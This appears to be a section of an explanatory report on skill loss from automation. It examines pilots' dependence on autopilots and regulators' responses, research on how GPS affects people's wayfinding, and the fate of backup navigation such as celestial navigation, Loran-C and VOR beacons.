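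Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study*, published in Aviation Week, that an ICAO working group has since concluded that training and guidance have not kept up with cockpit technology, and that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills. ICAO also has the panel that the four countries asked for. In 2026, seven years after the request, the panel's work still included reviewing automation dependency and possible remedies, Straume (2026) told a conference of air traffic controllers in *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*.

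### What the 2022 circular recommends

The 2013 working group had also recommended new guidance on automation, which the FAA took nine years to produce. According to ICAO's *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a committee of regulators and industry representatives began making detailed recommendations in 2015, and the FAA published a draft for comment in February 2022. The final version, Advisory Circular 120-123, appeared that November.

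The FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) is not legally binding, although it repeats some requirements that are. It is much more specific than the alerts. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly an entire departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially a whole flight. It also recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle switched off, including all three. Under its guidance, the captain should decide each time whether conditions are suitable, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue, the crew's experience and the state of the aircraft.

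The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible, because the simulator studies link recent practice to precision but don't establish how much practice is enough. But without a quota, inspectors have no minimum to hold airlines to.

Long-haul flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest, which leaves each pilot with few take-offs and landings. The FAA wants airlines to make sure that every pilot regularly gets time at the controls.

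The FAA warns in its circular that pilots know many of the standard hand-flying simulator exercises so well that the exercises may not reveal their real level of skill. An earlier NASA experiment found that responses pilots rehearse in predictable training sessions may not carry over to surprises in flight. The FAA suggests less familiar tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. It also recommends continuing each exercise to its natural end. Instructors usually stop once the aircraft is stable, so they don't see whether the crew could handle the rest of the flight. If the trim system keeps pushing the nose up or down, for example, the crew should have to diagnose the fault, work through the checklists and land the damaged aeroplane.

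This advice is consistent with Casner's results, in which pilots' navigation suffered more than their steering. The FAA likewise attributes many manual errors during abnormal events to weak cognitive skills.

EASA updated its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, in June 2025, 12 years after the original. In it, EASA refers airlines to the American circular but is more cautious about extensive hand-flying with passengers on board, and asks airlines to assess carefully the conditions in which pilots may practise. The bulletin remains voluntary, as EASA decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive. Airlines in Europe could therefore keep policies ranging from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height.

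### Why pilots still fly so little by hand

Airspace rules also push pilots towards automation. Above 29,000 feet, regulators have cut the minimum vertical gap between aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000, which saves fuel and makes room for more flights. Aircraft must hold their height accurately to fly this close together, so airlines have to use the autopilot there. Pilots who want to practise flying by hand at cruising height must do it in a simulator.

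Airlines increasingly use satellite-based departures and arrivals, in which the flight computer follows a precise path that does not depend on ground beacons. By the time of the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 such procedures, and seven of the ten busiest US airports had significantly increased their number of satellite-based arrivals between 2010 and 2013. The FAA requires aircraft to have the right equipment for these procedures but lets airlines decide how pilots use it. In practice, the precision required and the workload make pilots more likely to use the autopilot. The FAA was encouraging pilots to practise flying by hand, but its own modernisation programme was reducing their opportunities to do so, and the auditors expected this to continue.

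Airlines' policies matter at least as much as regulators'. For its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, sent a questionnaire to more than 8,000 people in aviation and received responses from 5,650 pilots. Of those who answered a question about hand-flying, only 36% said their airline allowed and supported it without any limits. The figure was 57% in Europe, 55% in North America, 29% in the Asia-Pacific region and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Nearly every airline has some restrictions, so this is a demanding test. On a later question, 2,358 of 4,044 pilots said their airline encouraged hand-flying when conditions were suitable, while 1,238 said their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible before landing.

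Many pilots rarely fly with all automation off. Of 3,113 pilots who estimated how often they flew an approach without the autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, 1,650 answered "never". Only 168 of 3,778 reported recently hand-flying in high-altitude cruise, and IATA found that pilots seldom train for this in the simulator either. French investigators identified the same gap in training after the Air France accident.

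When IATA asked pilots when they would avoid hand-flying, they most often mentioned bad weather, poor visibility, busy airspace and fatigue. Each choice is prudent, but together they mean that pilots get little practice at hand-flying in difficult conditions, where the automation may still fail.

Some pilots avoid practising hand-flying because they fear that flight-monitoring software will flag an imperfect approach. The monitoring is meant to find safety problems early, but pilots told IATA that their managers used the data to punish them, and some mentioned warning letters. In the survey, 37% of 3,452 pilots said they had been reluctant to disengage the autopilot, for reasons including this fear, fatigue, weather and lack of confidence. IATA recommends that airlines monitor hand-flying without punishing anyone. EASA wants airlines to use flight data to closely monitor how hand-flying affects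 precision. That is reasonable, but it could discourage the practice EASA recommends if pilots already distrust the monitoring.

The survey gives only weak support for a loop in which pilots who lose manual skill rely more on automation and so lose more skill. IATA asked pilots what they would do if they lost track of the situation with the autopilot engaged, and 79% preferred to leave the automation on. Of those who explained why, 96% wanted to reduce their workload, and only 6% (155 of 2,718) cited lack of confidence in their manual flying, though pilots may not like to admit such doubts, even anonymously. When IATA asked what degrades manual flying, pilots most often put airline policy first, followed by lack of practice.

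Pilots who answer such a survey are probably more interested in hand-flying than the average pilot. Only 4% of those who gave a region were North American, so the results are weak evidence about airlines under the FAA's rules. The unflattering findings about airline policy are somewhat more credible because they came from the airlines' own association.

Sunjoo Advani, an aviation training consultant, presented a newer survey of airlines at a conference in 2025. Advani developed the presentation with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale's article on the survey that December gives both numbers). About 30% admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly manually. About 17% offered practice only in the simulator, while every European airline in the survey said it used both the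 simulator and ordinary flights. Respondents disagreed about whether regulators should make some practice on ordinary flights compulsory.

The sample is so small that 17% is about four airlines. The respondents were also describing programmes they ran themselves, and Advani was sceptical of some of the European answers. The more useful finding may be that several airlines still did not know how well their own pilots could fly, nearly a decade after the auditors found that the FAA lacked enough data.

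### From five people in the cockpit to two

By the time regulators were debating pilots' skills, airliner crews had already shrunk. In the 1950s a long-haul airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios removed the need for the radio operator, and self-contained navigation equipment replaced the navigator. Flight engineers remained longer, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without one. Earlier Boeing 747s had carried a flight engineer, but the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, needed only two pilots.

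Eliminating the flight engineer's job is harder to reverse than a decline in a pilot's skills, because designers also removed the engineer's panel and airlines stopped training people for the role. Accident rates kept falling, so the change did not make flying more dangerous overall. An institution can lose the ability to go back without being worse off if the replacement is reliable enough.

Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone for some or all of a flight. In the first version, two pilots would be aboard, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew. In the more ambitious version, a single pilot would fly the whole way. EASA commissioned a study of both, and in 2025 the researchers concluded that they could not show even the first version to be as safe, with current cockpits, as flying with two pilots on duty. Their concerns included a pilot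 falling ill or asleep while alone, the grogginess of a colleague woken in an emergency, and the loss of a second person to catch mistakes. The requirement for two pilots stayed in place.

By September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, and a demonstration in Cologne included AI systems for the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Such requirements would not in themselves allow a pilot to fly an airliner alone. In the same month the FAA withdrew an authorisation that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the previous rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Unions are resisting any cut in the number of pilots on airliners, and the International Transport Workers' Federation announced in *Aviation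 workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it had joined a campaign called "Safety Starts with 2".

Smaller crews could improve or erode pilots' flying skill. If long-haul flights no longer carried relief pilots, each remaining pilot would make more of the landings. But hand-flying takes attention, and while one pilot does it, the other now watches the flight path and handles the radio. A pilot alone in the cockpit would have to do those tasks too, and so would have good reason to leave the autopilot on.

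### Did the response work?

Nobody has shown that regulators' response restored pilots' skills. To show this, a regulator would need to test comparable pilots before and after a change in training or policy, and neither the FAA nor EASA has published such a comparison. The alerts and bulletins mostly described the problem. They gave airlines that already favoured hand-flying an official reason to continue, but did not require airlines that opposed it to change.

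The training rule has probably slowed the loss of the skills it covers, at least among US pilots. They now have to practise handling stalls, upsets and unreliable airspeed, and people generally retain what they rehearse. It is unclear how much this helps in a real surprise, since refresher training of this kind gave the pilots Casner studied no advantage.

Under the definitions used for all these cases, airline pilots' reliance on automation is partly countered. In the US, binding rules limit this reliance in simulators, and pilots everywhere still fly most take-offs and landings by hand. Beyond that, the limits depend on what each airline chooses to encourage.

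The third question is whether the means of going back disappear, and for the most part they have not. Airliners still have manual controls, simulators can reproduce almost any failure, and regulators keep some ground radio beacons as a backup for satellite navigation. The FAA forbids using the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off, unless it has approved a lower height for that aircraft. The losses are limited to hand-flying in high-altitude cruise and the crew jobs that no longer exist. Instructors may be the next weak point, because if they lose the skill of manual flying, their students will have more trouble regaining it. Advani described asking a senior instructor to fly straight and level with the automation off and the flight controls in their most basic mode, and the instructor had a tough time. Advani has seen others struggle in the same way, though this is only one consultant's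 observation.

The fourth question is what happens when pilots use automation less. The answer is clear only for the first few hours, when many pilots fly and navigate worse. It is less certain whether regular hand-flying then restores their skill, but pilots who have practised recently perform better, which suggests that it helps. Hand-flying in good conditions does not seem to cause much trouble. Many of IATA's respondents said it had not led them into an unstable approach in five years, although one said this was because nobody at the airline practised it. Airlines could answer much of this by using flight data they already collect to compare the same pilots before and after a policy change.

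## What satellite navigation did to people's wayfinding

Regulators test pilots' flying throughout their careers, but nobody tests whether drivers can still find their way without help, so the evidence on satellite navigation comes from psychologists, who have mostly tested volunteers over short periods, often in virtual environments. People who follow turn-by-turn directions learn less about the places they pass through. It is much less certain that years of following directions weaken people's general ability to find their way, and there is little evidence that weaker ability in turn makes people use satellite navigation more.

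### What turn-by-turn guidance replaces

Wayfinding means working out and following a route without being told each turn. It draws on three kinds of knowledge: landmarks, routes and mental maps. A nurse who has started work at a new hospital knows some landmarks, such as the church on the corner. She also knows a route as a series of turns tied to those landmarks, such as left at the church, then second right. She may also have a mental map of how the church, the hospital and the station lie relative to one another, which lets her work out a short cut she has never walked or find a way round a closed road.

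*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two strategies people use in an unfamiliar place. In the spatial memory strategy, they learn where landmarks are in relation to each other and build a mental map, which relies on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In the stimulus-response strategy, they learn to make a particular turn at a particular spot, which relies on the caudate nucleus, a region involved in forming habits. The stimulus-response strategy works well on a daily commute but is less flexible.

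Turn-by-turn guidance locates the traveller, calculates the route and stores the turns. The traveller only has to match each instruction to the street, which is close to the stimulus-response strategy and requires no mental map.

Satellite navigation also gives people information they couldn't get from memory. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 249 young adults, who said they used GPS most often to check journey times and traffic. A driver who knows the way and only checks for jams still gets practice at wayfinding.

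Failing to learn one place is different from losing the ability to learn places. A tourist who follows directions around Lisbon for a week may come home with little idea of how the city fits together, yet be as good as ever at learning the layout of Porto. Researchers can measure how little people learned about a route by testing them just after they travel it, but to measure a loss of ability, they need to put heavy and light users somewhere new, without directions, and compare them.

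### Learning less about one place

The evidence that directions reduce what people learn about a place is fairly strong, because experimenters can decide who gets which aid. In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues compared people who walked routes with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after an experimenter had led them along the route. Topete and colleagues, summarising this and later work, report that the GPS users drew worse sketch maps, pointed less accurately to landmarks and found the task harder. In a simulated driving experiment, spoken directions made people worse at recognising scenes from the route and slower at repeating it. In another study, people who learned a layout from a mobile map judged distances less well than people who used a paper map.

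Paper maps and GPS both help people navigate, but Krakauer points out that their users remember different amounts even after similar exposure to the same routes, so "use it or lose it" is too simple a rule. Krakauer's explanation involves the tool's transparency, or roughly how far users can follow its working. Map readers have to work out where they are and which way to turn, which people following GPS directions don't need to do.

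Attention probably matters too. People listening for the next turn may not notice what they pass, or may lose track of it as they look back and forth between the screen and the street. A small screen may also show an area in pieces that are hard to put together.

Brain scans are consistent with the idea that people do less of the mental work when they follow directions. *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* (Javadi and colleagues, 2017) describes a study that scanned volunteers as they navigated a simulation of central London. When volunteers found their own way, activity in the hippocampus varied with the number of onward connections from each new street. The researchers did not find this pattern when volunteers followed instructions. However, lower activity during one journey does not necessarily mean that the hippocampus has become weaker.

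All these experiments show only what people learned about one place over a short time. Someone who did badly after following directions might still do well the next day in another town with a paper map.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

To find out whether years of GPS use weaken people's general ability to find their way, Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They questioned each driver in detail to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers then had to navigate two virtual mazes without aid.

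In the first maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the background. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. A driver who had learned that the object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but a driver who had learned to go left when the pyramids came into view would choose the wrong path. After the second maze, which had eight paths, the drivers drew a map of it and explained how they had found their way.

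Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse. Lifetime use correlated at −0.22 with scores on the first trial after the regrouping, −0.22 with the quality of the maps and −0.26 with the number of landmarks the drivers noticed. GPS use therefore accounts for about 5 to 7% of the variation between people on these measures. Lifetime use had no significant relationship with six of the 11 measures, including how quickly drivers learned each maze.

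Weaker navigators may simply have used GPS more. About three years later, the researchers invited all 50 drivers back for an unplanned follow-up, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply in map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and in the second trial after the regrouping (−0.68).

Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS use had caused the decline. They reasoned that if people were using GPS to make up for poor ability, heavier users would rate their sense of direction as worse. They found no such relationship among the 50 drivers (the correlation was 0.07). Among the 13 who returned, GPS use was not significantly related to changes in self-rated sense of direction.

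Thirteen people are far too few to support that second step. The correlation was 0.29, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.92 to 0.98. The results fit a very strong tendency for people to use GPS more as their sense of direction got worse, but also a very strong tendency to use it less.

Self-rated sense of direction is also a poor substitute for measured ability. Among the 50 drivers, people who rated themselves highly did no better in the eight-path maze and slightly worse in the other maze after the regrouping. If weak navigators used GPS more without realising they were weak, this check would miss them.

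The results also differed between the two parts of the study. Among the 50 drivers, lifetime GPS use predicted scores on the first trial after the regrouping but not the second. Among the 13 in the follow-up, later GPS use predicted changes on the second trial but not the first. The second trial partly tests whether people learn from their mistakes, which could explain the difference. Seven of the 22 correlations in the follow-up were significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but many of the measures overlap. The study justifies running a larger one but does not establish that GPS use damages spatial memory.

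### Larger studies and the meta-analysis

Two other studies also linked long-term use to poorer ability. Ishikawa reported in 2019 that people with more experience of in-car navigation found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, regardless of their self-rated sense of direction. He measured navigation with only three trials. Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2019), in *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities*, linked long-term use to weaker skill at mentally rotating objects and imagining other viewpoints, which in turn predicted poorer learning of new places. They measured GPS use with a single question.

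A much larger study found no significant link between reliance on GPS and how well people navigated in a game. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people in the United States to play Sea Hero Quest, a phone game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. Earlier research had found that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real cities. The players also filled in Dahmani and Bohbot's GPS reliance scale, and the researchers analyzed six of its seven questions. Scores on the scale were almost unrelated to how efficiently people navigated, and the sample was large enough to detect even a small effect.

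This result does not directly contradict the Montreal study, because the tasks were different. The game levels had few landmarks, while several of Dahmani and Bohbot's findings concerned how well people noticed and used them. But the result is evidence against a broad decline in wayfinding among people who rely on GPS.

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, brought this research together in a systematic review and meta-analysis. From 907 articles, they found 23 studies to review and pooled 18 of them. Hedrih (2024), in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, a news report on the review, gives the results for each outcome:

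| Outcome | Studies reviewed | What researchers measured | Association with GPS use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | 11 | What people learned about a particular environment | Slightly poorer |
| Sense of direction | 11 | People's ratings of themselves on questionnaires | Slightly poorer |
| Wayfinding | 11 | How people got from one location to another | Not significant |

Both significant associations were very weak, and 69% of the studies had a high risk of bias. The finding on environmental knowledge mostly concerns how well people learn particular places, an effect the short experiments had already established. The finding on sense of direction reflects people's opinions of their own ability. Wayfinding is the closest of the three to the skill people worry about losing, and it had no significant link with GPS use. But with so few sound studies, a small effect could have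 gone unnoticed.

Research since then has not strengthened the case for a decline. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 and over, 82% of whom used satellite navigation. More frequent users rated their own orientation ability lower, but they did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. The participants had been driving for nearly 50 years on average and had learned to find their way long before they could buy a satnav, so the study provides little evidence about people who have always had one.

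Satellite navigation may help some of these drivers stay mobile. Users drove about 6,900 miles a year and non-users 5,500, and among people with poor wayfinding ability, users also drove more than non-users. Older people who have trouble finding their way often cut back on driving, so staying mobile could benefit them considerably. But people who drive further also have more reason to buy a satnav, and the two explanations can't be separated using the study's data.

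### What happens when people practise

Nobody appears to have published the most useful experiment, which would be to take turn-by-turn directions away from a random half of a group of regular users for several months and test everyone's wayfinding before and after.

In *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency*, Marquardt, Vockert and colleagues (2025) had 38 healthy people aged 62 to 84 spend three weeks finding locations around a medical campus in Magdeburg, Germany. A phone app showed them their targets on a map but left them to plan the route. They became significantly better at pointing towards places on the campus and at drawing maps. A control group of 20 people walked just as far without having to navigate and did not improve.

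*The impact of a smartphone‐assisted real‐world wayfinding training on spatial memory performance*, an earlier pilot with eight people, describes the method more fully. The map disappeared once participants set off. They could reopen it, but did so less often as the training went on.

The study is encouraging about older people's ability to learn, but it doesn't show that they regained a lost skill. The researchers did not select people who depended on satellite navigation. They also ran the pointing test in a virtual copy of the campus where the training took place, so participants may have learned that one place well without becoming better navigators elsewhere.

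### Does weaker ability lead to more use?

Papers about AI often describe the loss of skill as a loop. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital where senior radiologists lose their unaided skill through disuse, juniors learn from the AI's annotations, and doctors and AI increasingly confirm each other's judgements. Satellite navigation looks like an everyday example. Topete and colleagues consider a loop in which people who lack confidence in their navigation rely on GPS, which gives them less practice and makes them rely on it more.

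Most of the evidence that weaker ability leads to more use concerns people's confidence in their ability. In Topete's survey, people who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (a correlation of −0.56) and were more anxious about finding their way (0.43). People with a poor sense of direction also reported using turn-by-turn directions more, but the link was much weaker for checking journey times and traffic. Among the older drivers Morrissey and colleagues studied, those who doubted their own ability used satellite navigation more, whether or not they did badly on the tests.

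Some of that doubt may be justified. Topete and colleagues tested how well 61 of their participants learned the layout of a virtual campus, and those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse. In a 2022 eye-tracking study, *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, dependent users were as fast and accurate as others but looked at the target more often, which the researchers took as a sign of less efficient searching.

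It is therefore reasonable to believe that people who doubt their sense of direction use GPS more. This would be a feedback loop only if GPS use also caused the doubt, and none of these studies shows that it did. Many people had a poor sense of direction before satellite navigation existed.

Dahmani and Bohbot's study is hard to use as evidence for a loop in which people who feel they navigate poorly use GPS more and then get worse. The study found that people with a poor sense of direction did not use GPS more, and if that is right, the loop's first step is missing. But the study's argument that GPS use causes decline depends on the same finding. Without it, weaker navigators may have chosen to use GPS more, and the evidence that GPS harmed them would be much weaker. The 13 drivers who returned three years later relied on GPS in more situations than before, although they did not feel significantly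 more dependent on it. Phones and navigation apps also improved during that time.

People seem to break quite easily out of a smaller loop, which could form in a single place. Someone who follows directions to a new office may not learn the way, and so need directions again the next morning. However, Topete's respondents said they used turn-by-turn directions less and less as they repeated a journey. Those with a poor sense of direction used directions more overall but cut back by about as much as everyone else.

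These were people's own reports, but phone records support them. In *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026) recorded how long 217 people in Canada and Australia used Google Maps over two weeks. People used the app less in familiar surroundings and more when they travelled further. How much they used it was not related to their sense of direction or their ability to rotate objects mentally.

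About 12% of the satnav users in Morrissey's study used their satnav for the whole of a familiar journey. This group had the highest annual mileage and the best average score on one of the orientation tests, though the differences in scores were not significant. They may have wanted traffic warnings rather than directions.

### Directions that help people learn

If directions hinder learning because people stop noticing their surroundings, directions that draw attention to the surroundings should do less harm. In *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, researchers gave some drivers instructions that mentioned a landmark at the turn and added some information about it. These drivers learned more about their surroundings than drivers who heard standard instructions, and did not find the task more effortful. The researchers tested them within an hour, so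 it is unclear how long the benefit lasted. It is also unclear whether naming the landmark alone would have been enough.

Showing landmarks on a display can also help people learn their surroundings. *Using virtual global landmark to improve incidental spatial learning* (Liu, Singh and Lin, 2022) tested a system that keeps the outlines of major landmarks constantly in view, as a mountain on the horizon would be. Among 55 people who explored a virtual environment, those who had the system drew significantly better maps afterwards. *The influence of landmark visualization style on task performance, visual attention* (Kapaj, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compared realistic and abstract landmarks on a mobile map in an outdoor experiment. People with low spatial ability looked more at the actual landmarks and learned the directions between them better when the map showed realistic ones. This is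 promising because people who find navigation difficult have the most reason to use such an aid.

Navigation aids can also leave some decisions to the traveller. *NavMarkAR* (2023), a paper on an augmented-reality aid for older adults, describes two examples. Clemenson and colleagues used an audio beacon that conveyed the direction and distance of the destination but didn't specify any turns. Newcomers to an area became better oriented with the beacon than with turn-by-turn directions. Huang and colleagues let people choose their own path within a marked area, and these people also learned more about the layout.

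Replacing the screen with a voice may not be enough to preserve spatial learning. *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation* found that a purely visual GPS was the least suitable for building a mental map in a virtual driving game, but spoken turn-by-turn directions also impaired learning in the earlier driving experiment. The beacon probably worked because people still had to decide where to turn.

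These experiments tested how well people learned a particular place, usually soon afterwards. They do not show that years of using such an aid would make someone a better navigator than years of using ordinary directions. Drivers who are late may also not want to choose their own route. Landmark instructions seem the easiest to adopt, since they still specify exactly where to turn.

### The four questions for individual users

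Following turn-by-turn directions reduces what people learn about the places they travel through. The evidence that it also weakens their general ability to navigate consists of small correlations and a follow-up study of 13 people. The largest study found no such correlation, and some of those found elsewhere probably arise because weaker navigators use GPS more.

There is little evidence that any loss of wayfinding ability then leads people to use satellite navigation more. People who are less confident in their wayfinding tend to use it more, but no study has followed the same people over time to see whether use weakens their ability and whether they then use it more. Most people also appear to need directions less as they get to know a place.

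Individuals can still go back to finding their own way fairly easily. Streets still have signs and landmarks, and a phone can also show an ordinary map. Anyone can turn off the spoken directions and practise on a journey where getting lost would not matter. Institutions such as navies have a harder task, because they need trained crews and working backup equipment in case the satellite signal fails.

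People who stop using satellite navigation have trouble at first in places they have never learned. The Magdeburg study suggests that even people in their seventies can learn such a place within a few weeks if they have to find their own way. It is not known whether heavy users would also become better navigators in general.

People therefore depend on satellite navigation in places they do not know, but the evidence so far does not show whether that dependence keeps growing or has stabilised. Nobody has tracked unaided ability for long enough to see whether it fell and then levelled off. The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people who have had directions on their phones since they first travelled alone, and who may never have learned to build a mental map.

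## Keeping backups for satellite navigation

A navy or an aviation authority cannot produce transmitters, receivers and trained people on the day the satellite signal fails. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars and later resumed the training. The US government closed a network of ground transmitters and has not replaced it. The FAA kept part of an older network of radio beacons as a backup.

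Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates them with false signals, so the receiver may show a wrong position that looks normal. Solar activity can also disrupt satellite signals. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that disturbances in the upper atmosphere in January 2026 interrupted the correction service that makes GPS precise enough to guide aircraft down towards a runway. This happened over three days in Alaska and the contiguous United States, although less precise guidance continued.

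### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

To find a ship's position from the stars, a navigator uses a sextant to measure a star's angle above the horizon, notes the exact time, and calculates a line on which the ship must lie. Lines from two or three stars cross at the ship's position. The method requires a clear sky and a lot of practice, but it doesn't depend on a transmitter.

*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, reports that the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities, stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000. The Naval Academy at Annapolis stopped in 2006, and all training in the subject in the fleet ended the same year. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) gives 1998 for the Academy. The course may have shrunk in stages, but the Navy's date is probably safer.

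Ryan Rogers, an Academy instructor, told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that the Navy gave up celestial navigation "because computers are great", and that the problem was the lack of a backup. The newspaper attributed the subject's return to the growing threat of cyberattacks, but Arneson considers cyberattacks a less likely cause of failure than worn equipment, electrical faults or satellite malfunctions.

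Ship's navigators began learning the method again in 2011. The Academy resumed teaching it in summer 2015, on the orders of the Chief of Naval Operations. The Navy also added the subject to its manual of core competencies for officers to make the teaching last.

Third-year students at the Academy got three hours on the principles of celestial navigation, with homework and tests, as part of an advanced navigation course. Nearly 600 students also saw the method used on summer cruises. The Navy's Surface Warfare School in Newport gave officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, according to the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator. These figures date from when the subject returned, and the Navy may have changed the courses since. Three hours can teach students how the method works, but hardly prepares them to find a ship's position reliably years later.

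The Navy could easily restart instruction in celestial navigation because the knowledge had survived elsewhere. The textbook was still available, and the Academy's offshore sailing team was navigating by the stars in a race to Bermuda. But for about ten years new officers had gone to sea without any instruction, so they had never learned the skill, rather than losing it through disuse.

### The end of Loran-C in the United States

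Loran is a radio navigation system that the Allies used in the Second World War. Ground stations send out precisely timed pulses, and a receiver measures the differences between the arrival times of pulses from different stations. Each difference places the ship or aircraft somewhere on a curve, and its position is where the curves cross. The signals are powerful and low in frequency, which makes them much harder to jam than satellite signals. At the height of the Cold War, Loran covered 70% of the northern hemisphere, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

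The later version, Loran-C, had 18 stations in the contiguous United States, six in Alaska and 24 monitoring sites, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2010), which ran it. *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error that Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), a commentary from the think tank FPRI opposing the closure, put the running cost at about $36 million a year.

In October 2009 the president signed a law that allowed the closure of Loran-C on two conditions, which Justia's *Coast Guard January 7, 2010* (2010) reproduces from the official notices. The Coast Guard had to certify that ending the signal would not make navigation at sea less safe, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that the country did not need Loran-C's infrastructure as a backup for GPS. Both did. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) scheduled the shutdown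 to start about 8 February 2010 and end on 1 October. Its alert to mariners, *Termination of the Loran-C Signal*, described the closure as part of a pledge to eliminate unnecessary federal programmes and encouraged Loran users to move to GPS.

The US has looked at a successor several times since. In October 2023 the Department of Transportation asked companies about eLoran, a modernised and more precise version of the system. Four months later it told the Coast Guard that neither it nor the Department of Defense wanted the old Loran sites (Department of Transportation, *Federal Register Public Notices*). In June 2026 a House subcommittee questioned five witnesses about GPS and possible complements to it (Inside GNSS, *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT*, 2026). In December, *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), a column from RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups, still urged the Pentagon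 to establish a national ground-based system. A defence official had mentioned "ground-based GPS" for military bases that October, but did not say whether civilians could use it.

### Successors in Britain and South Korea

Britain and France ran Loran-C with other countries until the end of 2015, then closed the network because Europe's satellite system, Galileo, was about to start. Britain kept one transmitter as a source of accurate time. It now plans an eLoran network of six transmitters, according to RNTF, and France has announced that it will join.

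The money comes from a £155 million package for navigation and timing, announced in the UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. The science minister said the sum would cover four years, according to *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*. About $92 million (roughly £71 million) is for starting work on eLoran, according to GovConExec's *UK Invests $202M to Strengthen National PNT Services*. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology expected to publish a tender notice in May 2026 and to award contracts from the 2026–27 financial year, so Britain was still buying its system more than a decade after closing the old one. The defence ministry has signed a separate £6 million contract for a version that troops can carry, according to the UK government's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming proof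 navigation tech*.

South Korea never closed its Loran stations, and it is further ahead. Its oceans ministry says in Inside GNSS's *Republic of Korea (ROK) Leading Global Collaboration on eLoran* that jamming has intermittently left ships in the West Sea without a GPS position since 2010. The ministry responded by upgrading Loran-C to eLoran. *실측치 보정 시뮬레이션 기반 개선된 eLoran 서비스 커버리지 예측* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three working transmitters that cover the West Sea, with reference stations at three ports to improve accuracy. The service is still a pilot. Keeping the old stations only partly explains South Korea's lead, because repeated jamming also gave it a stronger reason to act than Britain had in 2015.

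### The beacons the FAA kept

Pilots can navigate without satellites by using VORs, older ground beacons that they tune to one after another. When the FAA announced in 2011 that it would start closing VORs, it first proposed to shut about 500 of nearly 1,000. Private pilots objected through their association, and the FAA cut the number to 308, according to AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs*. By July 2025 the plan was to keep 594 and close 302, according to the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025).

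The FAA calls the remaining beacons the Minimum Operational Network. They cover the contiguous United States, and the FAA has approved many of them for use up to 70 nautical miles away, instead of 40, at 5,000 feet above the ground. A pilot who loses GPS at or above that height should be able to fly from beacon to beacon until the signal returns. The pilot can instead divert to one of 194 designated airports and land using ground-based radio guidance. At least one of these airports should be within 100 nautical miles. Neither option requires air traffic control to have the aircraft on radar.

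Most airliners have a better backup. They can measure their distance from several ground stations at once, and the flight computer combines these distances with readings from onboard motion sensors to work out the plane's position. The FAA is adding about 123 of these stations. It aims to finish covering the high-altitude routes in 2027 and the 62 busiest airports in 2035.

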